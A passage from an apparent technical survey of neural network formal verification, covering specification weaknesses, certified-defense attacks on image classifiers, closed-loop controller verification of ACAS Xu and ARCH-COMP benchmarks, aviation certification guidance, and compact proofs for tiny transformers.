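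**Verified code.** Checking the program itself covers the order of operations, the precision and any mistakes in translating the network to C. This approach leaves the least to trust of the three, but users must still trust the compiler, the processor and the software verifier. It is also the least practical at present, because the tools could handle so few complete networks.

For a small controller on an embedded chip, the three remedies can be combined. Tools such as onnx2c and keras2c translate networks into self-contained C programs, which fixes many of the choices that an ONNX file leaves open. If the program also uses integers, its result no longer depends on how a processor groups the additions, and exact verification is possible for networks with a few hundred neurons. It is much harder to fix the exact computation of large networks on GPUs, because their speed depends on parallel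 sums, merged layers and short floating-point formats. Testing these networks on the final system can reveal large discrepancies, but it can't extend a proof to every input.

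## Whether the verified property captures the intended safety

A correct proof about the right network may still not establish the intended safety, because the verifier checks only the input region and output condition that a person chose. For images and text, people usually have to specify local robustness instead of defining the right answer. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, argue that such a definition would be no easier to write than a program that does the task directly.

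### What small regions leave out

Geng and colleagues measured how far apart images of the same digit are in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. For every digit, even the two closest images differ by well over 0.05 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest ε in the 2021 competition was 0.05, so proofs of robustness around all the training images would cover none of the test images.

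Enlarging the regions around training images to cover test images can make the property false. In one example, the network misclassifies an image at distance 0.2 from a training image of a 1. That training image is also the closest one to a test image of a 1, but the test image is much further away. Any region around the training image wide enough to include the test image would also include the misclassified image, so the property would be false.

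Ideally, a property would cover the inputs that the network will meet in use, which researchers call the data manifold. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so small regions around known data must stand in for it. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) notes that most verification work still relies on such regions.

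A fast certifier can avoid the coverage problem by checking each new input as it arrives. The Lipschitz certifier, for instance, needs only milliseconds per image. However, new inputs are unlabelled, so the certificate shows only that similar inputs get the same answer, which may be wrong.

### True certificates for wrong answers

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which makes classifiers give wrong answers with certificates. Most attacks look for a tiny change that pushes an image just across the boundary between two classes, but this one looks for a larger change that moves the image well inside the wrong class, where its neighbours all get the same wrong answer. To keep the change hard to notice, the attack penalises shifts in average colour, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and unequal changes to red, green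 and blue. It mostly lightens and darkens parts of the picture smoothly. In one case, it made a classifier label a black swan as a hook.

The table shows results for the attack on randomized smoothing, the certification method based on random noise. It gives the average certified radius for unaltered images and for altered images that the classifier gets wrong.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Unaltered | Altered and misclassified |
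|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the misclassified altered images had larger certificates than the unaltered images at every noise level. On ImageNet, this was true only at the lowest noise level, but the attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for that dataset. The attack also worked on networks trained with interval bounds. At ε = 8/255, about 33% of altered CIFAR-10 images received a wrong class and a certificate, while about 28% of unaltered images received the right class and a certificate.

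A certificate can be true even when the label is wrong. In one ImageNet example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.13, and an altered version, which received a different class, had a radius of 0.24. Every image within a certified radius gets the same class as the image at its center. Since the two classes differ, the certified regions cannot overlap, and the images must be at least 0.37 apart. The altered image's certificate therefore does not cover the original. It becomes misleading when a user takes a large radius as a sign that the label is correct.

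A certificate can help an attacker, who can skip searching within the certified radius because it contains no counterexamples. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest successful change to the input 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

### Doubtful labels

Local robustness assumes that the original label is right and that every input in the region should share it. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined how often these assumptions fail. They used α,β-CROWN to find counterexamples for three digit classifiers and three CIFAR-10 classifiers. In one counterexample, the network's answer changes from 0 to 6, but the original image, labelled 0, also looks like a 6, and a person might well accept either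 answer.

They call such a case a false positive. To find more without asking people about thousands of images, they polled other classifiers. They counted a label as acceptable if at least three of nine classifiers chose it for digits, or at least four of 13 for photographs. By this test, 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 photograph counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives.

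A manual check of the results for one network per dataset found many false positives that the poll had missed, although most counterexamples were still real errors. False positives rose from 48 to 79 out of 695 for digits (11.4%, although the paper states 12.86%) and from 12 to 35 out of 615 for photographs (5.7%).

Wrong labels can also let a faulty network pass verification. If an image labelled 7 actually shows a 1, a proof that the network answers 7 throughout the region shows that the network misclassifies the image. Geng and colleagues found several MNIST images that look alike to people but have different labels.

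Afzal and colleagues propose a more lenient property, under which the network may give any answer that the poll accepts for the original image. With this change, α,β-CROWN could prove 1,682 digit properties instead of 1,572, and false positives on the hand-checked network fell to 22 of 682. However, if several classifiers in the poll share a mistake, the new property permits it.

### A camera that moves a hundredth of a millimetre

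Changing every pixel independently by up to ε is a poor model of how a real camera's images change. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, instead tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when a robot's camera moves. Its designers used a dense three-dimensional scan to compute what the camera would see as it moves, and recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values. The verifier checks every image within those limits.

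The camera movements are tiny, for example a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards. A robot travelling at 10 centimetres per second covers that distance in a ten-thousandth of a second. The verifier also has to consider images that no camera position could produce, because the pixel limits let 5,376 values vary independently even though a single number determines the camera's position.

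*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports tests with rotations of up to 5 degrees and movements of up to 1 metre, which are 20,000 and 100,000 times as large as those in the MetaRoom tests. Depending on the direction, the verifier proved robustness in 5% to 73% of cases for digits and 7% to 83% for CIFAR-10. It proved none for traffic signs, but it ran out of time on 178 of those cases, so some may be robust. The networks differ from the MetaRoom ones, but the results suggest that a proof for a microscopic movement is weak evidence of robustness to an ordinary one.

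### Boxes that stand in for meaning

Sentences have no brightness scale, so there is no obvious ε for text. The safeNLP benchmark uses the following method to turn "sentences with the same meaning" into a region:

1. Take a sentence that the network should recognise, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot.
2. Generate variants with changed letters or words, and have the language model Vicuna rephrase the sentence.
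3. Use Sentence-BERT, a network that represents sentences as lists of numbers, to convert every variant into a point with 30 coordinates, called its embedding.
4. Find the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These limits form the smallest box that contains all the variants.

The verifier then checks that a small classifier assigns every point in the box to the "positive" class. One classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, so the safety claim also depends on Sentence-BERT working correctly.

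A box contains much more than the variants used to build it. In two dimensions, the smallest box around the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1), which is far from both. In 30 dimensions, a box has about a billion corners, most of which mix coordinates from different sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap, and note that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to real sentences. So a counterexample may be a point that no sentence can produce, and a proof may cover very few sentences that anyone would write.

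The box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question about being human. If the new sentence's embedding helps define the box, the property requires the classifier to make a mistake. People cannot easily spot this by inspecting the box, because they have no way to convert its points back into sentences.

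A new phrasing of the original question may fall outside the box. Casadio and colleagues found that larger balls around embeddings contain more unseen sentences but are harder to verify. Boxes built from variants did better on both measures, partly because of their size and partly because their shape fits the sentences more closely. Rotating the boxes can improve the fit further. Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting how many new sentences fall inside the verified regions and how often sentences of the wrong class do, alongside the share of properties proved.

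All 1,080 safeNLP properties require the classifier to output the positive class, so a classifier that always output it would satisfy them all. It would also be useless, because it would treat every sentence as a question about robots. Such proofs therefore need to be read together with the classifier's accuracy on negative examples.

### Mistakes in writing the property down

An author can choose a property well and still make a mistake when writing it in a form that a verifier can read. The competition's format, VNN-LIB, describes counterexamples to the property, so the author has to negate it by hand.

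Suppose an image shows a cat and the other classes are dog and bird. The network is robust if cat scores higher than both throughout the region, so a counterexample is any image in the region for which dog *or* bird scores at least as high as cat. If the property file has "and" instead of "or", the verifier looks for an image for which both score at least as high as cat. An image with scores of 5 for cat, 6 for dog and 1 for bird is a real counterexample, but it doesn't meet the mistaken condition. The verifier could correctly find that no image meets that condition and report "holds" for a network that is not robust. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the file for a single image property can run to thousands of lines.

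A property can also cover the wrong inputs if its limits are in the wrong units. Networks often receive normalised inputs, meaning values rescaled to a convenient range. Suppose a network expects the distance in feet divided by 10,000. A requirement for distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet should then use the limits 0.15 and 0.18. If the author enters 1,500 and 1,800 instead, the verifier's proof may be correct, but it will cover distances of 15 to 18 million feet, where no aircraft encounter occurs.

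Yes-or-no inputs can also take meaningless values during verification. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", the usual shortcut lets the input take any value between them, so the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither yes nor no. Allowing only 0 and 1 avoids this but adds cases to the search.

Swapped limits, as in the earlier example with φ₃, leave a region with no inputs, so the property holds for any network and proving it gives no information about the one being verified. A simple safeguard is to first run a query with only the input conditions, which checks whether any input meets them.

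### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Matthew Daggitt, one of the developers of the new VNN-LIB 2.0 standard, announced its release on the field's mailing list, vnn-list, in December 2025. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give each query a precise mathematical meaning. They also formalised the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts fit together.

An author must now declare the number type and dimensions of each input and output, for example 32-bit numbers in a 28-by-28 grid. Software can then reject a reference to a pixel outside the grid or a comparison between incompatible number types. The old format left unstated whether the verifier could treat the network as if it computed without rounding. An author can now allow this by choosing the type "real", accepting that the result may not hold for the deployed network.

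Version 2.0 can also describe several networks, several copies of one network, and conditions on values inside a network. Previously, benchmark designers had to change the network to fit the format. For a power grid benchmark, they built the calculation of constraint violations into the network because the format had no trigonometric functions. For another benchmark, in which small networks jointly find entries in a database, they trained one larger network to replace the group. A proof about the replacement doesn't automatically apply to the original system.

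The new standard still allows several of the earlier mistakes. Authors still describe counterexamples, so they can confuse "and" with "or". The type check covers number formats but not physical units, and it accepts swapped limits. A query's meaning also depends on the network file, and the ONNX format used for that file still has no formal definition of its operations.

Two higher-level languages address some of these problems. Vehicle lets an author state a property in the original units, along with the conversion to the network's inputs, and generates the verifier's query automatically. CAISAR can link a property to a dataset and send it to many verifiers. Users then have to trust the translation software. All the main benchmarks in the 2026 competition had a version in the new VNN-LIB format, but tools used the old format when they did not support a construct in the new one.

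### Broader properties and their assumptions

Global robustness removes the dependence on chosen examples by requiring stability around every possible input. In its simplest form, no useful classifier can satisfy it. If one moves from an image of a 0 to an image of a 6 in steps smaller than ε, the answer has to change somewhere, and the images on either side of that step break the property. A weaker version requires stability only where the network is confident:

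for every x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, if the confidence at x is above a threshold κ, then x and x′ receive the same class.

This allows the classification to change near the boundary between classes, but someone must choose κ, and the network's confidence must be a reasonable indicator of which inputs are borderline. The property also covers meaningless images, so it may fail because of inputs that never occur, and it doesn't require the network's answers to be correct.

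Geng and colleagues define input regions by which neurons are active. For each digit, they find the neurons that are active, and those that are inactive, for at least 99% of that digit's training images. They then use a verifier to check whether every input with this pattern is classified as that digit. For the digit 1, Marabou proved this for a pattern that covers 959 of the 1,135 test images, or 84%. But the network being checked now helps define the property. If it represents two kinds of input alike, they may share a pattern, and the proof would then show that both get the same class, even though that class is wrong for one of them. Across all ten digits, 24 test images matched the pattern of a digit other than their label.

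Generative models can describe realistic changes. In one competition benchmark, a generator takes a digit and a few control values and produces slanted versions of the digit. The verifier checks a classifier on every image the generator can make within a range of those values. In another, a generator draws a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. These properties have few varying inputs and resemble real changes more closely than pixel noise does, but they assume that the generator can produce every relevant image. If it never learned to draw a car in fog, the proof doesn't cover fog. The two networks in the second benchmark were also trained together, so the estimate could match the requested distance even when a person would judge the car in the picture to be nearer or farther away.

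Other properties come from engineering requirements. Collins Aerospace supplied a benchmark of networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Besides robustness, its properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when the inputs change and to stay within an expected range under given conditions. Verifying such properties can show that an answer is reasonable as well as stable. But if a requirement is flawed, the property based on it will be too, as the acceptable violations of φ₂ in ACAS Xu showed.

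Software can also derive requirements from data or from older algorithms that do the same job as the network. *AutoSpec* (2024) proposes scoring a set of properties by how much real data falls within their input regions and how often the correct outputs meet their conditions. Both scores are needed, since a property that allows any output is true of every network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) applies similar measures and finds that some earlier hand-written properties covered few of the situations seen in practice. These methods assume that the data or the older algorithm is a good guide to correct behaviour.

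### Why prove narrow properties

Casadio and colleagues defend local proofs because even a small region contains many untested inputs. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, a proof rules out every attack of that kind on the image, including attacks by methods not yet invented. Ghiasi and colleagues also stress that their attack doesn't invalidate the certificates.

The assumption that every input in a region has the same correct label is safer when the region is small. If each pixel changes by one brightness step, a clear picture of a cat still shows a cat, so a counterexample is almost certainly a fault in the network. A larger ε includes more of the changes that matter in practice, but also more images whose correct label is disputable. A counterexample in a small region is therefore useful to a developer, although verifying the network there is far from enough to call it safe.

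A narrow proof can also be enough for a component with a narrow job. safeNLP's designers suggest using a verified classifier to screen questions before they reach a larger system. The remaining danger is in how people describe the result. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), which introduces faster verification algorithms, warns that confusing the formal meaning of "robustness" with the everyday one could lead to complacency.

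## Networks that control physical systems

When a network steers an aircraft, each turn changes the distances and angles that the network receives a second later. A property such as φ₃, which concerns head-on encounters in ACAS Xu, covers a single run of the network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on dozens of consecutive runs and on how the aircraft move between runs.

A network that controls a physical system runs in a cycle that engineers call a closed loop. A sensor measures the system's state, the network turns the measurement into a command, and the system moves under that command for one time step before the network runs again. Engineers call the physical system the plant, and the equations that describe its motion are its dynamics. A property of the network alone is an open-loop property.

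Suppose a robot drives towards a wall x metres away. Once per second, the network reads the distance and outputs how far to move, u = ReLU(x)/2, so the next distance is x − u. The robot covers half the remaining distance each second and never reaches the wall. A verifier can also prove the open-loop property that the network never outputs a move longer than the distance it receives.

If the sensor reads 0.3 metres too high, a robot that starts 2 metres from the wall moves to 0.85 metres and then to 0.275 metres. The sensor then reads 0.575 metres, the network outputs a move of 0.2875 metres, and the robot hits the wall. The open-loop property still holds, because the move is shorter than the distance the sensor reads.

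### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible initial states and computes, for each step, a set that contains every state the system can reach. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the period the analysis covers. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so tools compute larger sets that contain them.

Take the robot with an accurate sensor and a starting distance between 2 and 4 metres. Interval bounds give the following two steps:

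1. Since x is between 2 and 4, u is between 1 and 2. The next distance is at least 2 − 2 = 0 and at most 4 − 1 = 3.
2. Since x is now between 0 and 3, u is between 0 and 1.5. The next distance is at least 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 and at most 3 − 0 = 3.

The true distances are 1 to 2 metres after one step and 0.5 to 1 metre after two, but the computed range grows from 2 metres wide to 3 and then 4.5. After the second step, the computed range includes positions behind the wall, so the analysis cannot prove that the robot is safe. As in the two-ReLU example, interval bounds ignore the relationship between two quantities, here x and u, and each step starts from the overly wide range from the previous one.

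Linear bounds avoid the problem here, because for positive x the next distance is exactly x/2. Most real dynamics are nonlinear, so some overestimation remains at every step. Splitting the initial set also helps. If the analysis treats 2 to 3 metres and 3 to 4 metres separately, the first step gives 0.5 to 2.5 metres instead of 0 to 3.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how to apply an ordinary network verifier to a system controlled by a neural network. They write the controller and the dynamics as a single function, bound its outputs over a box of states, and use those bounds as the input for the next step.

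### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Open-loop proofs about the ACAS Xu networks do not guarantee safety. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions, but found encounters in which they do not.

They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately.
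- The sensors are perfect.

An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is outside the system's range. It counts as unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The ownship's speed ranges from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's from 0 to 1,200.

Bak and Tran's method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. All states in a grid cell then produce the same advisory, so one run of the network covers the whole cell. The search works backwards from the collisions:

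1. Divide all the unsafe states into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell in that earlier set, and keep the cells where the advisory is the one that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves that set unreachable, or until the aircraft are out of range, which gives a complete unsafe encounter.
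5. Replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If there is no collision, use a finer grid and search again.

In under a minute, the search usually found a collision that also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four of these collisions in detail.

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear |
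| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, and the network turns it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft start at different altitudes, and the network keeps ordering right turns until they meet |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" shortly before the collision |

The encounter in which the network turns the ownship back is the most worrying, because the aircraft would not have collided without the system. They come within 254 feet about a minute after the encounter begins. In the encounter with the slow intruder, the switch happens when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The angle θ then jumps from −π to π, although the intruder has barely moved, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably causes the collision. The case with the fast ownship is marginal, because the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when their altitudes coincide,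 just inside the 500-foot limit.

None of these encounters contradicts the proof of φ₃, which covers only ownship speeds of at least 980 feet per second. Katz and colleagues proved properties of individual advisories in particular regions, not that a sequence of advisories keeps aircraft apart. Bak and Tran's result also concerns an early prototype. They analysed only the networks, so their result doesn't show whether the lookup table the networks approximate would fail in the same encounters.

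Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. The fastest ownship in any of these collisions flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. When the altitudes differed at the start, the average fell to 0.07 per batch. These figures are not estimates of the risk in real traffic, because the simulations drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range.

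Bak and Tran proved safety for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the system with rounded inputs, not to the original networks. A manufacturer could make the proof apply to a deployed system by building in the same rounding, usually with a small loss of performance.

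### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Reachability analysis normally covers a limited number of steps. A certificate function can cover all future steps with a condition that a verifier checks for one step at a time.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state. It works like a measure of energy: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step. If g(x) is the state that follows x under the network's control, the last condition is

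V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

For the robot, V(x) = x works with κ = 1/2, because the distance to the wall halves every second.

The condition has to hold throughout a region that the system cannot leave, and that region often has a curved boundary, while α,β-CROWN works on boxes. Li and colleagues therefore choose a box B and a limit ρ, and have the verifier prove that every x in B satisfies at least one of these:

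- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is in B

Any state in the box with V below ρ then leads to another such state with a smaller V, so the system stays in that region and approaches the target. The verifier treats V, the controller and the dynamics as one function and checks the condition by branch and bound.

Close to the target, the Lyapunov function V and its decrease are both almost zero, so even slightly loose bounds can prevent a proof. For systems that move continuously, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target. The proof then shows that the system enters this region and stays there, but not that it reaches the target exactly.

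A barrier function h proves that a system stays safe, whether or not it settles. It is zero or positive on a set that contains no unsafe states, and negative outside that set. For a system that moves continuously, its rate of change must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x) for some α > 0, wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

h is zero on the boundary, so the condition prevents it from decreasing there, and the system cannot cross. If the robot moves continuously at x/2 metres per second, h(x) = x satisfies the condition with α = 1/2.

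A control barrier function gives a weaker guarantee. It shows that every safe state has at least one permitted command that meets the condition. The network might output a different command, so proving the controller safe requires checking the condition with the network's own output.

Researchers often train a second network to serve as V or h. Training can only make the conditions likely to hold, so a verifier still has to check every state. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls this check the main challenge because interval bounds are often useless over large regions and SMT solvers scale poorly. The paper instead uses limits on how sharply the function can curve. ReLU networks are also difficult to check because they have no derivative at their kinks. According to *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*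 (2025), earlier methods for handling this could reject valid certificates.

Training can make a network easier to verify. For a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, Li and colleagues report that a model trained with the verifier's bounds in its objective was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

### What tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify control systems, has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax) on 12 benchmarks. Not every tool attempted every benchmark.

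| Benchmark | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | All four tools proved it |
| Cart on a spring | Stay within limits or reach a target, with three controllers | Three tools proved all cases, and immrax proved two |
| Unicycle | Reach a target within 10 seconds | Three tools proved it |
| Vertical collision avoidance | Keep two aircraft apart, in eight variants | Three variants hold and five fail |
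| Single pendulum | Reach a range of angles and stay there | Three tools proved it, and immrax found a violation |
| Double pendulum | Stay within limits, with two controllers | One controller passes and one fails |
| Airplane | Keep position and angles within limits | Fails |
| Attitude control | Avoid an unsafe range of orientations and rotation speeds | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | Rise to a set altitude and stay there | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
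| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance | Unsolved |
| Navigation | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, with two controllers | Both controllers pass |
| Cart and pole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | CORA proved it for a smaller initial set |

For attitude control, the report's table lists a violation found by immrax, but its text describes immrax's result as a proof.

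The docking benchmark shows how over-approximation grows on a realistic problem. Simulations look stable, but the set CORA computes expands until it is too large to prove anything. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of initial speeds in both directions. On the quadrotor, it had to shrink each of six initial ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original set's volume.

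The cart and pole are difficult to verify because the network runs every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the 10 seconds the property covers. CORA's proof uses initial ranges 40% as wide as the originals in each of four dimensions, so it covers about 2.6% of the intended initial states.

All the controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The training method also affects verification time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the navigation controller trained the standard way, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. The tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several of them.

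### Assumptions about the world

A closed-loop proof is about equations, and it applies to a real machine only if the equations describe that machine well enough. A proof that relies on favourable assumptions is less convincing because real conditions may be worse, though a system that fails even under those assumptions provides a more convincing counterexample.

The dynamics include how people respond to the system. In the vertical collision avoidance benchmark, a pilot can follow an advisory with different accelerations. If the aircraft initially descends at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove it safe when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but find a collision when the pilot always chooses the worst permitted one. The safety proof therefore doesn't cover every pilot who follows the rules. Some benchmarks simplify the physics much further. The airplane benchmark,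 for example, sets mass and gravity to 1 and has no separate model of aerodynamic forces, so it mainly tests the tools.

Proofs can allow for disturbances such as wind, but only up to a stated limit. Suppose a Lyapunov function V halves at each step, and a disturbance can then add at most 0.1. A system that starts with V at or below 0.2 will stay there, because half of 0.2 plus 0.1 is 0.2. If a gust adds 0.3, V can rise to 0.4 and the guarantee no longer holds. Among the 12 benchmarks, only the unicycle's equations include a disturbance term, an acceleration error of at most 0.0001. JuliaReach treats this error as constant for the whole run, so its proof doesn't cover an error that varies over time.

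An analysis can include sensor errors by letting each measurement differ from the true state by a bounded amount, which makes the computed sets larger. The ARCH-COMP controllers and the networks in Bak and Tran's analysis instead receive the exact state. An earlier simulation study of the ACAS Xu networks included sensor noise and found a near-collision probability of about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that such a result cannot show whether the noise or the network caused the collisions.

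Assumptions about a controller's timing have already changed a verification result. Most ARCH-COMP tools assume that the single pendulum's controller runs every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between, and three tools proved the property under that assumption. immrax assumes that the controller responds continuously, and found a starting state from which the pendulum does not reach the required range in time. These results can both be correct, because the tools analysed different systems. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, reported a disagreement on the same benchmark a year earlier.

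Bak and Tran's safety proof also has a timing gap, because it checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. The gap does not affect the collisions that Bak and Tran found, and they note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

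### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts in principle that formal methods can supply evidence about machine learning. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, concludes that these methods can help assess a model's stability and robustness, and whether it behaves as intended. The report links this evidence to key certification objectives in EASA's existing machine learning guidance, but does not recommend particular methods or tools.

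Such evidence is about the model, and the ACAS Xu collisions show why it isn't enough for a whole aircraft system. An applicant who proves that a network is robust would still need evidence about the closed loop, including the sensors and the pilot's response.

The rules are still being developed. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the specifications cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. They will cover reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, at a later stage. The proposal therefore leaves out the method used to train some of the ARCH-COMP controllers, including the one for spacecraft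 docking. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint industry standard, ED-324 (also known as ARP6983), for developing and checking aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE plans to publish a separate analysis, due in June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

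## Formal proof for large language models and the software around them

A large language model has billions of parameters, reads and writes text, and runs once for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, unlike the small controllers and image classifiers that verifiers can handle today. A developer who wants a formal guarantee can try to prove something about the model's weights, the effects of its actions in a mathematical model of the world, or the ordinary software that it writes or runs inside. By late 2026, AI was writing millions of lines of proof about software, but proofs about the weights of language models had only reached toy examples.

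### Proofs about a very small transformer

Language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to weight the influence of each part of the input on the result. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers. Each has a single attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, and its task is to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks are right for 99.92% of inputs.

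The property differs from local robustness, because it covers the whole input space at once:

average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs ≥ b.

A proof consists of a calculation that turns a network's weights into a number b, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

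The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. Shorter proofs use mechanistic interpretability, working out from the weights what algorithm the network has learned. These networks find the largest number in a list by giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copying whatever they attend to. For the list 12, 30, 29, 5, about 77% of the attention goes to 30 and almost all the rest to 29, so 30 gets the highest score.

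The order of the numbers has little effect on the networks' output. One proof therefore checks only lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the worst possible order. Its length grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, compared with the fifth power for the exhaustive proof. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of the 102 proof strategies.

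| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Shorter proof using more of the learned algorithm | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, with a cruder limit on the errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points of proved accuracy. Even shorter proofs lose much more, because the learned algorithm describes the weights only approximately. The rest of the weights looks like noise, and a proof must allow for the most damage that noise could do. If ten leftover terms can each shift a score by 1, they may nearly cancel in practice, but the proof must allow for a shift of 10. In one of the weakest proofs, such allowances reduced the proved accuracy to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained errors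 as a key obstacle.

Proven bounds would be looser for a language model than for a smaller network because it has many more layers. Checking every input is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of how a network works, since a more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound. Judging explanations may be the most practical use of compact proofs for now.

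Average accuracy is also a weak guarantee against an attacker. A network proved 99.99% accurate on this task could still fail on more than 1,600 inputs, and an attacker would choose one of those.

### What the billion-parameter certificates cover

Some kinds of proof now work for very large networks. Hu and colleagues built image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and certificates of local robustness. For a given photograph, the certificate guarantees that no change of overall length ε or less changes the class the network assigns. At ε = 1, these classifiers improve the share of ImageNet photographs provably classified correctly by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-certified networks.

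An ε of 1 is small for a photograph. In an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, a change of this size could turn a single value from 0 to 1, or shift every value by about two-thirds of one brightness step.

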